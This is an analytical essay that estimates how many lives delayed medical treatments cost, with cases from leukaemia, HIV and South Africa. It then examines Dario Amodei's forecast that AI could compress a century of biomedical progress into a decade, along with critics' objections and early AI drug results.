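Suppose that *N* people a year fall ill, the cure rate rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the whole improvement arrives *s* years sooner than it did. The number of extra cures is

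*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *s*.

If the disease kills everyone treatment doesn't cure, this is also the cost of delay, the number of people who die because a treatment arrives later than it could have.

A hypothetical disease has 1,000 new patients a year and the cure rates Amodei remembers, 50% with the old treatment and 95% with the new one. The old treatment cures 500 of each year's patients and the new one cures 950. If the new treatment arrives one year sooner, one more year's patients receive it and 450 more of them are cured. If it arrives four years sooner, 1,800 more are cured.

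The total doesn't depend on how suddenly the cure rate rises, which Amodei doesn't specify. In this table, the rate first jumps and then climbs gradually, with 1,000 patients each year.

| Cure rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Extra cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% | |
| Jump, one year sooner | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% | 450 |
| Climb | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% | |
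| Climb, one year sooner | 65% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 450 |

With the jump, all 450 extra cures fall in Year 3. With the climb, there are 150 in each of the first three years. The totals match because moving the curve a year earlier takes away one year at the old rate and adds one year at the new rate, whatever happens in between. If *p*(*t*) is the cure rate at time *t*, then

*N* ∫ [*p*(*t* + *s*) − *p*(*t*)] d*t* = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *s*.

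The left-hand side is *N* times the area between the two curves, and it still works when the simple formula doesn't. For example, if the number of patients grows by 10% a year from 1,000 in Year 1, the jump gives about 545 extra cures and the climb about 497. If the number stays at 1,000 a year, and researchers find the treatment a year sooner but hospitals still reach the 95% rate only on the original date, the total is less than 450 because only part of the curve has moved.

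Counting cures gives a patient of 25 the same weight as one of 85. Researchers therefore often count life-years, the extra years that patients live. If the cure would have let the 450 patients live 20 years longer on average, they lost 9,000 life-years to the year's delay. If it would have given them 5 years, they lost 2,250. Researchers can also use life-years to count the benefit of treatments that prolong life without curing anyone.

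### From the trial to ordinary patients

The formula uses the rate that ordinary patients achieve, which clinical trials tend to overstate. Imatinib is a well-documented example. It treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, by blocking the single abnormal protein that drives the disease. *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first trial began in June 1998 and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in May 2001, after a review of less than three months. That was five years before Riccardo Amodei died, so chronic myeloid leukaemia can't be the disease in his son's story.

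In the main trial of imatinib, 89% of patients were alive after five years. *The impact of introducing tyrosine kinase inhibitors on chronic myeloid leukemia survival* (Di Felice, Roncaglia and colleagues, 2018) examines survival outside trials, using the cancer registries of two Italian provinces, which list every case. Hospitals there first bought the drug in February 2002. Five years after diagnosis, 47% of patients diagnosed before then had not died of the leukaemia or a related cause, compared with 81% of those diagnosed afterwards. The registries recorded 357 cases in 17 years, or 21 a year, so by the formula each year of delay meant about seven fewer five-year survivors in these provinces.

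The number of new cases hardly changed over the period, which makes it unlikely that survival rose only because doctors had started finding milder cases. The later patients were about four years younger on average, but most of the improvement remained after the team adjusted for age.

Older patients had lower survival than younger ones, but their survival improved more. Five-year survival rose from 69% to 95% among patients under 65, and from 8% to 51% among those over 74. A year's delay therefore meant about 43 fewer five-year survivors per 100 older patients and 26 fewer per 100 younger ones, although a younger survivor usually has more years ahead. The figures for the over-74s are rough because they come from only 46 patients in each period.

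The improvement also took time to reach everyone. *Population level survival of patients with chronic myelocytic leukemia in Germany* reports that five-year survival in 2002–2006 was 69% in Germany and 73% in the United States, and that it rose by 12 and 17 percentage points over that period. So patients were still gaining in 2006 from a drug that the FDA had approved in 2001. Doctors may have been slow to switch, some patients stop taking their pills, and in many countries the price limits access.

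The formula also leaves out relapses, so a cure rate measured after one year can be too optimistic. Imatinib had failed 17% of the patients in its main trial by the fifth year. People saved from one disease also die of others, which matters most for the old. On the other hand, the formula counts only new patients, and a better drug may save people who are already ill. Di Felice and colleagues found lower mortality among such patients once imatinib arrived, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

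The formula also applies only if the earlier treatment is the same as the later one. If researchers save the year by testing less, doctors may start with the wrong dose or miss a serious side effect, and the early patients will do worse than *p*₁ implies. If the treatment doesn't work at all, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and patients get only the side effects.

### HIV and the arrival of combination therapy

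HIV treatment changed in 1996, ten years before Riccardo's death, and researchers have measured a delay in its history. In the 1980s people lived for about a year on average after an AIDS diagnosis, according to *Antiretroviral Drug Discovery and Development*, a history by NIAID, the US government's institute for infectious diseases. The FDA approved the first drug, AZT, in March 1987. AZT interferes with the enzyme that HIV uses to copy its genes, but the virus makes so many copying errors that resistant versions soon appear, in some patients within days. AZT also had serious side effects, though a later trial found that a lower dose reduced some of them.

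In December 1995 the FDA approved the first protease inhibitor, a drug that stops new HIV particles from maturing. The next year, researchers found that three drugs together could suppress the virus for a long time, because it would have to become resistant to all three at once.

*A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir* (Hammer, Squires and colleagues, 1997) compared three drugs with two in 1,156 patients whose immune systems were badly damaged. Over about nine months, 11% of the patients on two drugs developed a new AIDS-related illness or died, compared with 6% of those on three. The safety board stopped the trial in February 1997 because the difference was already clear. The effect on deaths alone was less certain, because only eighteen patients died on two drugs and eight on three. Those numbers are compatible with anything from almost no reduction in mortality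 to about an 80% reduction.

Results from ordinary clinics were more dramatic. Palella, Delaney and colleagues (1998), in *Declining morbidity and mortality among patients with advanced human immunodeficiency virus infection*, followed 1,255 very ill patients in eight American cities. In 1995, there were 29.4 deaths for every 100 patients followed for a year. By the second quarter of 1997, the rate was 8.8. At those rates, a year's delay would have meant about 206 more deaths that year for every 1,000 such patients. The patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, but the stronger the drugs they took, the lower their mortality. Patients with private insurance were more likely to get protease inhibitors and less likely to die.

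HIV drugs postpone death for as long as the patient keeps taking them, but they don't cure the disease, so life-years are a better measure here than cures. The number of patients changes, because people who would have died without the drugs stay alive and need treatment every year.

### Lives lost to delay in South Africa

In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, called AZT toxic, and he later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government restricted the use of donated nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby, and obstructed international grants. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) estimates how many people died as a result.

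For each year from 2000 to 2005, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients a feasible programme would have treated and the share who actually got treatment. In 2005, 320,000 people died. The team judged that the country could have been treating 50% of those in need, and it was treating 23%, so they attributed 27% of the deaths, or 86,400, to the government's decisions. The total for the six years was 334,300. This is again the area between two curves, but here the curves show the share of patients treated instead of the cure rate.

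The team assumed that treatment would have added 6.7 years to each patient's life, which gives about 2.2 million life-years. They added 1.6 million for some 35,000 babies who caught HIV from their mothers because the government had no proper programme to prevent it.

The estimate depends heavily on what share of patients South Africa could have reached by 2005. At 40%, the number of deaths falls to 226,800, and at 70% it rises to 503,300. The choice of 50% looks cautious, given that neighbouring Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%. The death counts behind the estimate are more doubtful. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, fitted a model to South Africa's death records and found that adult deaths from HIV peaked at 231,000 in 2006. The United Nations figures used by Chigwedere and colleagues appear too high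 by comparison, even allowing for the children they include. With the United Nations' own lower estimates, the total would be 240,000.

Johnson and colleagues also estimated the effect of delay in a later period. In their model, treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014. It would have prevented 2.20 million if the government had followed World Health Organization guidelines promptly from 2004 and most diagnosed patients had taken up treatment. The difference is about 480,000 deaths and, by mid-2014, about 2.7 million life-years. The two studies cover different years and compare the government's record with different alternatives, so their totals can't be added or compared exactly, but both estimate that hundreds of thousands of lives were lost.

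All these people died after scientists had found the treatment. Faster research would have saved them only if it had also made the drugs cheaper or the government more willing to use them.

### How much time approval takes

A drug usually spends years in testing before it reaches patients outside a trial. In *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, Stewart, Stewart and colleagues (2018) estimated how many years of life are lost during that time. They took 27 cases in which a trial had shown that a drug prolonged survival in an advanced cancer and the FDA had approved it. For each, they multiplied the gain in median survival by the number of people who died of that cancer each year. Erlotinib, for example, prolonged survival in the most common type of lung cancer by only about two months. But that cancer killed 1.35 million people a year, so they estimated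 that each year of delay lost about 230,000 life-years.

In the median case, approval one year sooner would have gained 79,920 life-years worldwide. The median time from discovery to approval was 12 years, and cutting it to five would have gained about 524,000 life-years.

These figures are upper limits because they are based on every eligible patient in the world getting the drug. Stewart and colleagues note that in Ontario, where the government pays, only 24% of patients with advanced lung cancer of this type received approved drugs. Their combined total of more than 19 million life-years for all 27 cases is even less reliable. They count the same 307,500 men for each of four prostate cancer drugs, for example, although a man who takes all four may not get the full benefit of each.

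A separate estimate for the bowel cancer drug bevacizumab shows how much the result depends on the number of patients assumed to be eligible. *Unintended Regulatory Caused Early Death* covers the 20 months between the report of the drug's main trial in June 2003 and its European approval in January 2005. It assumes that only a tenth of new patients qualified and that each would have lived four months longer, which gives 43,000 patients and roughly 14,000 life-years, or 8,600 for each year of delay. Multiplying all of Europe's yearly bowel cancer deaths by the survival gain that Stewart and colleagues used would give about 54,000 life-years for each year of delay, six times as many.

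Laboratory work and trials took up most of the delay in Stewart and colleagues' sample, and the FDA's review accounted for little of it. In 18 of the 27 cases, the FDA approved the drug before the final trial results appeared in print. *Treatment Access, Health Economics, and the Wave of a Magic Wand* makes the same point about Canada, and adds that the path from discovery to approval has lengthened from about eight years in the 1960s to between 12 and 15.

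But regulators do affect how much testing companies must do. The economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 American law that required companies to prove a new drug works before selling it. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 article critical of regulatory delay, he concluded in 1973 that the law had slowed the arrival of new drugs without making them measurably safer, and that consumers were worse off overall. A year later, another researcher, Wardell, described a "drug lag": Americans waited longer for the same medicines than patients in other developed countries did.

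The law was supposed to keep out drugs that don't work, so a fall in the number of new drugs isn't all harmful. The harm depends on how many good drugs the law delayed, which a count of new drugs doesn't show.

*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* also argues for accepting weaker proof when a disease is deadly. Regulators normally allow a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. For pancreatic cancer, the article reports that the best threshold is about 24% to 28% when the harm of approving a useless drug is weighed against the harm of withholding a good one. This is reasonable for a patient with months to live and nothing else to try. But suppose 90 of every 100 drugs in trials are useless. About two of those 90 would pass at the usual threshold, and about 22 would pass at 25%, which could outnumber the good drugs. Patients and doctors would struggle to tell which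 drugs to use, and a bad drug could take the place of a better one.

Testing can be faster without weakening the evidence. Stewart and colleagues recommend that a hospital be able to join an already approved trial as soon as it has a suitable patient, without first spending months on its own paperwork. In response to concerns about toxicity, they say that side effects missed before approval have rarely been a major problem with cancer drugs. Several of these researchers have received money from drug companies, which would benefit from faster approval, but readers can check the arithmetic using the published figures.

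There is little research on this kind of delay. *Impact of Systemic Delays for Patient Access to Oncology Drugs*, a Canadian review, searched 972 articles and found four that measured delays caused by the health system. Far more studies looked at delays in the care of individual patients.

### What a life-year is worth

Economists comparing medical progress with its cost have to put a price on the years of life it adds. One method counts what people produce and the money their survival saves others. *Economic Returns to Investment in AIDS Treatment* applied it to 3.5 million HIV patients in poor and middle-income countries over ten years. Treatment cost $14.2 billion and saved 18.5 million life-years. The benefits came to $34.0 billion, mostly because patients could work, but also because fewer children became orphans and fewer patients needed end-of-life care. One objection to this method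 is that it assigns almost no value to the life of someone too old or too ill to work.

The other common method starts from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. At that invented price, the 450 cures from one year's speedup would be worth $2.25 billion. Richer people can pay more, so the method can make the same cure look more valuable in a rich country than in a poor one.

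The choice of method greatly changes the answer. Stewart and colleagues report that health experts consider $50,000 to $250,000 per life-year a reasonable price for a new drug. Even at $50,000, the 18.5 million life-years from HIV treatment would be worth $925 billion, about 27 times the benefit measured by productivity and savings. A government in a poor country could never pay that price, but the comparison shows why people who agree on how many lives faster medicine saves can still disagree widely about its economic value.

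### Reasoning from one death

Riccardo Amodei's death makes the harm of delay easy to see because a better treatment followed so soon. Most families who lose someone to an incurable disease can't point to a date when a better treatment arrived, so his case is a poor guide to how much speeding up research would help in general.

Suppose 100 diseases each kill 1,000 people a year, and researchers find complete cures for two of them within the next four years. Of the 100,000 families who lose someone this year, 2,000 will be able to say that a cure came within four years. If every cure had come four years sooner, those 2,000 patients would have lived, but the other 98,000 would still have died. A listener who heard only from the 2,000 families would badly overestimate the benefit of earlier cures. The real proportion could be higher or lower than 2%, but we can't tell which from a single story.

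Even for Riccardo's own disease, the gap of three or four years in Dario Amodei's account doesn't show how much time researchers could have saved. Perhaps they were already working about as fast as anyone could, and more money or better tools would have gained them six months. Or perhaps someone could have made the key discovery ten years earlier.

The bias can also lead people to undercount deaths from delay. If a cure was within reach but nobody looked for it, the disease still seems incurable, and no one counts the patients who died of it as victims of delay. Long delays can also go unnoticed when a treatment succeeds. Hochhaus and colleagues date the discovery of the chromosome abnormality behind chronic myeloid leukaemia to 1960, four decades before imatinib reached the market. Researchers spent much of that time learning what the abnormality did, and it's hard to know how much sooner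 the drug could have arrived.

Stewart and colleagues' figures have a similar weakness, because every drug in their sample worked. If only one in ten experimental drugs works, speeding up a randomly chosen one by a year would gain about 8,000 life-years on average instead of 80,000. They answer that finding out quickly that a drug is useless is also worthwhile, since failed drugs compete with good ones for patients and money. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make 80,000 the typical gain. To estimate that, researchers would have to list experimental drugs before anyone knew which would succeed, and then follow all of them.

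## Whether AI could have brought the cure sooner

Riccardo Amodei needed a better treatment at least three or four years before it arrived. Whether AI could have saved that much time depends on what caused the delay. AI can speed up research, but trials also require long waits to see whether patients recover or relapse. Dario Amodei thinks AI can shorten most of the process. Many doctors and drug developers agree that it can speed up the research, but not that it can shorten the waits.

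### From an idea to a treated patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that researchers think they can act on to change the course of a disease. They look for a compound that acts on the target, improve the compound, and test it in cells and animals. Clinical trials follow in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 checks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results. If it approves the drug, the last step is for doctors to start using it.

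The table's figures for design and animal tests come from a model of drug development that researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. Its figures for trials and review come from a count by BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, covering 2011 to 2020. All are averages over very different drugs.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
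|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Varies, sometimes decades | Unknown | Searching papers and genetic data | Experiments to show that the target matters |
| Designing a treatment | 4.5 years | 51% | Proposing and ranking compounds | Making and testing them |
| Animal tests | 1 year | 69% | Predicting which compounds are toxic | Watching the animals |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Choosing doses | Watching for side effects |
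| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Choosing suitable patients | Recruiting them and waiting for results |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Finding patients, writing reports | The same, with more patients |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% | Preparing the application | The regulator's decision |
| Adoption | Months to decades | Varies | Finding patients who would benefit | Price, supply and politics |

By these figures, a drug takes 16 years from the choice of a target to approval, and more than ten of those years come after the first human test. Only about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post on X with more recent figures. According to the post, the 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of 10 years, and a mean of 14, to get from the first human test to approval. The account is anonymous and the post doesn't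 list the drugs, but its median is close to BIO's average.

AI already helps with some of the early stages. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that software can predict whether a new compound will be toxic. It can do this because researchers have large libraries of older compounds with known effects in people. She said AI also designs new molecules and finds breast cancer in mammograms. In her account, AI does well where somebody has already collected good data about the problem.

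Most drugs fail in phase 2, often because patients don't improve even though the drug acts on its target as intended. Choosing better targets would therefore help even if trials got no faster. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 58%, about 16 of every 100 drugs entering trials would be approved instead of 8.

AI can do less about the length of the trials. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders told investors in a letter that the company's work can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". That helps, but it takes only months off a process that lasts a decade. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years must run for five years after the last patient joins. Researchers can use an earlier sign instead, such as a shrinking tumour, but some drugs shrink tumours without prolonging life.

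Adoption of a new treatment depends even less on research. Leukaemia patients in Germany and the United States were still gaining from imatinib five years after its approval, and South Africans died because they lacked HIV drugs that other countries were already using.

### Fast discovery, slow trials

Suppose a treatment takes 6 years of discovery, including laboratory and animal tests, and 8 years of trials and review. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but trials and review take as long as before, the total falls from 14 years to 8.6, so the whole process is only about 1.6 times faster.

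| Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 8 years | 14 years | None |
| 0.6 years | 8 years | 8.6 years | 1.6 times |
| 0.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years | 3 times |
| 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.4 years | 10 times |

In general, if discovery takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*].

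Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster processor will speed up a program that spends part of its time waiting for something else. Here *f* is 6/14, so even instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.75 times faster.

Anthropic aims much higher. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that the company wants to shorten the entire timeline of life sciences research and development by a factor of ten. In this example, trials and review together would have to take less than ten months.

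A speed-up of 1.6 may still be enough to save a particular patient, because his survival depends on how many years sooner the treatment arrives. In the example it arrives 5.4 years sooner, more than the three or four years in Amodei's story. Suppose the treatment for his father's disease took 14 years to develop and reached patients at the start of 2010. Work on it would have begun in 1996, and trials in 2002. If discovery had been ten times faster from the start, the treatment would have arrived in the second half of 2004, more than a year before Riccardo died.

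But the AI would have had to exist in 1996. An AI that appeared in 2002 would have come after the discovery. If it had halved the length of the trials, the treatment would have arrived in 2006, perhaps too late for a man who had long been ill. Faster discovery often can't help a patient who dies three or four years before doctors adopt a treatment, because the treatment is already in trials while he is alive.

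These durations are invented. The real treatment might have been a new combination of old drugs, which needs little discovery, or the result of decades of basic research. AI could plausibly have brought the cure forward enough to matter, but nobody can say how much without knowing which treatment it was.

### The compressed 21st century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". That period would begin only once powerful AI exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026 or much later. He envisioned millions of copies of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed on tasks that last days or weeks and able to direct experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants.

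Amodei concedes to sceptics that cells and animals grow at their own pace, that biological data are often poor, and that the body is so complex that it's hard to change one part of it predictably. Trials add legal requirements and bureaucracy. He therefore rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would solve everything within days. He thinks 100 years of progress in one year is very unlikely, because experiments have to be done in sequence and some will go wrong.

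Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits because he imagines it doing a biologist's whole job, including running a laboratory and designing the experiments, and sometimes the instruments, that produce data. This is his answer to sceptics, who often say that AI can analyse data but can't produce more or better data.

Amodei bases his estimate of a tenfold speed-up on a claim about how biology advances. He guesses that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Most don't depend on one another, so many AIs could work on them at once.

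CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, is his main example. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This supports his view that people overlook things a more capable researcher might notice. However, no regulator approved a CRISPR medicine until late 2023, about 11 years later. If the insight had come in 2.5 years instead of 25, the whole process would have taken 13.5 years instead of 36. That would have been about 2.7 times faster, a larger speed-up than in the invented example because discovery took up a larger share of the time.

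The examples may also mislead. We now know which odd bacterial sequence led to CRISPR, but biologists in the 1980s had many other oddities to study, and most led nowhere. A better researcher would still have had to test many of them.

### Could trials take a year?

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on trials becoming shorter. He says that much of their slowness comes from drugs that barely work, since researchers need a great many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. A standard formula shows how strong this effect is. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference between cure rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, at the usual standard of proof, each of the two groups in a trial needs about

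*n* = 10.5 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

patients. If a treatment raises the cure rate from 50% to 55%, that is roughly 2,100 patients in each group. If it raises the rate from 50% to 95%, as Amodei recalls for his father's disease, it is about 16. The formula is approximate for such small groups, and a careful researcher would add a few more. Even so, a trial of that treatment could have been very small, which matters for a disease that Amodei's interviewer described as rare.

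Imatinib fits this argument well because it worked so clearly that it went from its first trial to approval in under three years. Amodei's own example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. Regulators cleared them in nine months, and he thinks they arguably should have done so in about two. But the vaccines had advantages that few drugs share. Tens of thousands of people volunteered, the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare, and governments paid for factories before the results were in.

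Small trials also miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures 1 patient in 100, there is an 85% chance that none of the 16 people taking it in a trial will be injured. A small trial can still take years, because doctors may need that long to see whether a patient who seems cured relapses.

Amodei expects a delay of about a year for each drug, with many drugs in trials at once. Suppose powerful AI produces ten years' worth of drug candidates every year, and each candidate spends eight years in trials. For the first eight years, patients get only the drugs that were already in trials when the AI arrived, which is eight years' worth of ordinary progress. In the ninth and tenth years, they get everything the AI produced in its first two years, which adds 20 years' worth and brings the decade's total to 28 years of progress.

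Now suppose trials take one year. The drugs already in trials complete them within about a year, and patients also get everything the AI produced in its first nine years, which is 90 years' worth of progress. The total is 98 years, close to the century Amodei predicts. On these assumptions, the AI's research is equally good in both cases, and patients see 98 years of progress instead of 28 because the trials are shorter.

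Hospitals would also have to run about ten times as many trials as now, and find patients for them. Amodei hopes better animal models, cell models and simulations will predict what happens in people, so that fewer trials are needed. He also says medical advances generally reach patients once somebody has developed them. That is truer of medicine than of many other technologies, but in South Africa it failed badly.

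### From the essay to the roadshow

In the essay, Amodei thought it possible to cut both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, though some rare and difficult cancers might persist. He expected medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease but said that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. For heart disease, he expected better treatment. He thought that most mental illness could probably be cured, but added that he was no expert in it. He wrote that these forecasts were not based on any rigorous method and would almost certainly prove wrong in their details.

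Amodei's cancer forecast goes further than the trend he bases it on. He says death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which puts human science on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 87% in a hundred years, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. To reach 95%, AI would therefore have to do more than compress a century of progress at the current rate.

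Amodei was much less upbeat in August 2026, when he wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people thought deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would work instead. In *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Constantin (2026) also reports a reply from an OpenAI employee, who pointed out that the pharmaceutical industry constantly delivers advances and people still distrust it. She thought the public would also judge AI companies on prices, lobbying and who ends up with the power.

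By September Amodei was again predicting that AI could help cure most diseases in 5 to 10 years, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic released the video for its roadshow, the presentation a company makes to investors before its IPO. In it Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

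EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compares the video with his 2024 essay. In the essay, the period began with the arrival of powerful AI, and each disease had its own, more limited goal, whereas the video used one phrase for all four.

Amodei's timeline hardly changed between the essay and the speech. He wrote in his 2024 essay that, if AI developed quickly, the world might see these advances in 7 to 12 years, which means between late 2031 and late 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in late 2036. But he left out most of the essay's conditions when he spoke to investors. He kept "I think", and he said elsewhere in the video that an "age of miracles" was possible "if we do this right". Even so, an investor who hadn't read the essay would have come away with a much firmer promise than its readers did.

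The setting matters too. In 2024 Amodei said he seldom talked about AI's benefits, partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they do. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes the biotech executive Rami Elghandour, who said that such a claim in an IPO pitch reeked "of desperation". Anthropic had little need to be desperate, since it went on to sell its shares above the price range it had given investors. But Elghandour had reason to object to a medical forecast in a sales presentation, because the speaker gains if the audience believes it.

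Amodei's Nasdaq speech nine days later was closer to the essay than to the video. He returned to his idea that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade and, Open Magazine reports, admitted that there were only early results so far.

### Doctors, drug makers and Gary Marcus

Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Eric Topol, an American cardiologist who is very optimistic about AI in medicine, also called the goal impossible and "unattainable". Both were responding to the claim in the roadshow video, and they are probably right about that. Millions of people already have Alzheimer's disease, and Amodei himself doubts that medicine can undo the damage. The essay's version is harder to dismiss, because drugs that prevent most new cases of a disease would be an enormous achievement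 even if the disease remained common for decades.

Several people who develop drugs objected to the timetable. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, wrote that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought a more realistic aim was to make advanced cancer a chronic disease, like HIV. Rod Wong, a doctor who calls himself an "AI bull", expects much shorter timelines but listed steps that developers aren't allowed to skip, such as tests in mice and meetings with the FDA.

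At the recent median of ten years, a drug that entered trials in November 2026 would be approved in November 2036, when Amodei's decade ends. The cures he promised would have to be in trials already or get through them unusually fast. His supporters can cite imatinib as evidence that real cures do get through fast. That argument is sound for a drug that clears a leukaemia within months, but weaker for Alzheimer's disease, where a prevention trial has to follow healthy people until some fall ill.

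Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, said that the outcome would be amazing but was "not likely". His post, which Marcus reproduces, gave two reasons. Scientists have yet to map most of biology, and randomised trials in people, which he called "the long pole in the tent", take longer than anything else. He expected AI to bring steady, incremental progress. Ricks has more experience of getting drugs approved than anyone at Anthropic, and trials are also the bottleneck in the invented example. Amodei could reply to the first reason that AI would mainly be used to map the biology. But that would tighten the timetable further, because researchers would have to understand these diseases before they could design the drugs and begin the trials.

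The investor and scientist Rich Law wrote that data exist for less than 1% of biology. He expected AI to produce a few better drugs slightly faster, but said they would still need 5 to 8 years of clinical testing.

Javorsky doubts that a lack of intelligence is holding biology back. By some estimates, medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, while the number of new treatments has stayed flat. She says there are already more scientists than laboratories and funding can support. She also says that, unlike physics, biology has no basic rules to reason from, and that computers covering the whole Earth could not simulate a minute of a human body from the laws of physics.

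Amodei has a good answer to the last point. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from data and did much better than decades of physical modelling. His answer on knowledge is less decisive. More papers don't necessarily mean better thinking, and if a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, then adding ordinary researchers would achieve little. But the same facts would also fit if the easy drugs were found first and each new one is harder to find. AI would still speed up discovery in that case, though probably not tenfold. And if scientists already lack laboratories, a million AI scientists in a data centre would have to wait for them too.

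Javorsky also lost her father, to cancer, more than ten years ago. When she went back to the medical literature, she found that the survival rate for his disease had barely changed. Amodei concluded that research should go faster, because a cure had come just too late for his father. Javorsky concluded that the money going into superintelligent AI, over $540 billion in 2026 by her figures, would save more lives in cancer research, where the US National Cancer Institute has $7.2 billion a year. Investors who gave up on AI wouldn't necessarily fund cancer research instead, but she is right that patients lose if AI draws money away from laboratories and trials, since AI's own discoveries would need both.

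Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, was the harshest. He wrote that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate, and that curing mental illness so quickly is "absolute fantasy". Amodei agrees in his essay that cancer is extremely varied, but he bases his forecast on general tools that would work against many kinds. The forecast is weakest on mental illness, because researchers often don't understand its causes well enough to know what a drug should target.

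Marcus also compared Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood tests that didn't work. The comparison is unfair in one important respect, because Holmes lied about what her machines could already do, and a court convicted her of fraud. Amodei was making a prediction, and three months earlier he had publicly said that his industry had not delivered. His prediction could still be reckless, though, and the roadshow video gave investors little help in judging how likely it was to come true.

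### What AI had produced by late 2026

The strongest evidence from patients comes from specialised software rather than from general models like Claude. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. The company went from target to first human trial in about two and a half years, less than half the time in the Eli Lilly model. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a phase 2 trial of the drug with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

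That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. The drug still needed larger trials and a regulator's review, which take four to five years on average. By the time the results appeared, rentosertib had spent longer in trials than in discovery.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, was further along. Its designers relied mainly on simulations of how molecules bind, with some machine learning, so not everyone would call it an AI drug. The Japanese company Takeda reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, leaving regulatory review as the main remaining step. Other drugs have failed. AI helped the American company Recursion quickly find a compound, REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, but the company still had to test whether it worked in patients. It dropped the compound in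 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm promising early results.

Claude's own results were at a much earlier stage. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models had designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a target protein, which is how many medicines work. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, protein engineers have historically needed months to make a new binder for each target, although specialised software had already sped this up. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded with 14 of 15 targets.

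Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, which makes the result more credible. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that this physical testing still takes weeks, whatever software is used. To turn a binder into a medicine, researchers must also show that attaching to the target does some good, that the protein survives in the body, and that it is safe in animals. A successful drug then takes, on average, about ten more years to get through trials and review.

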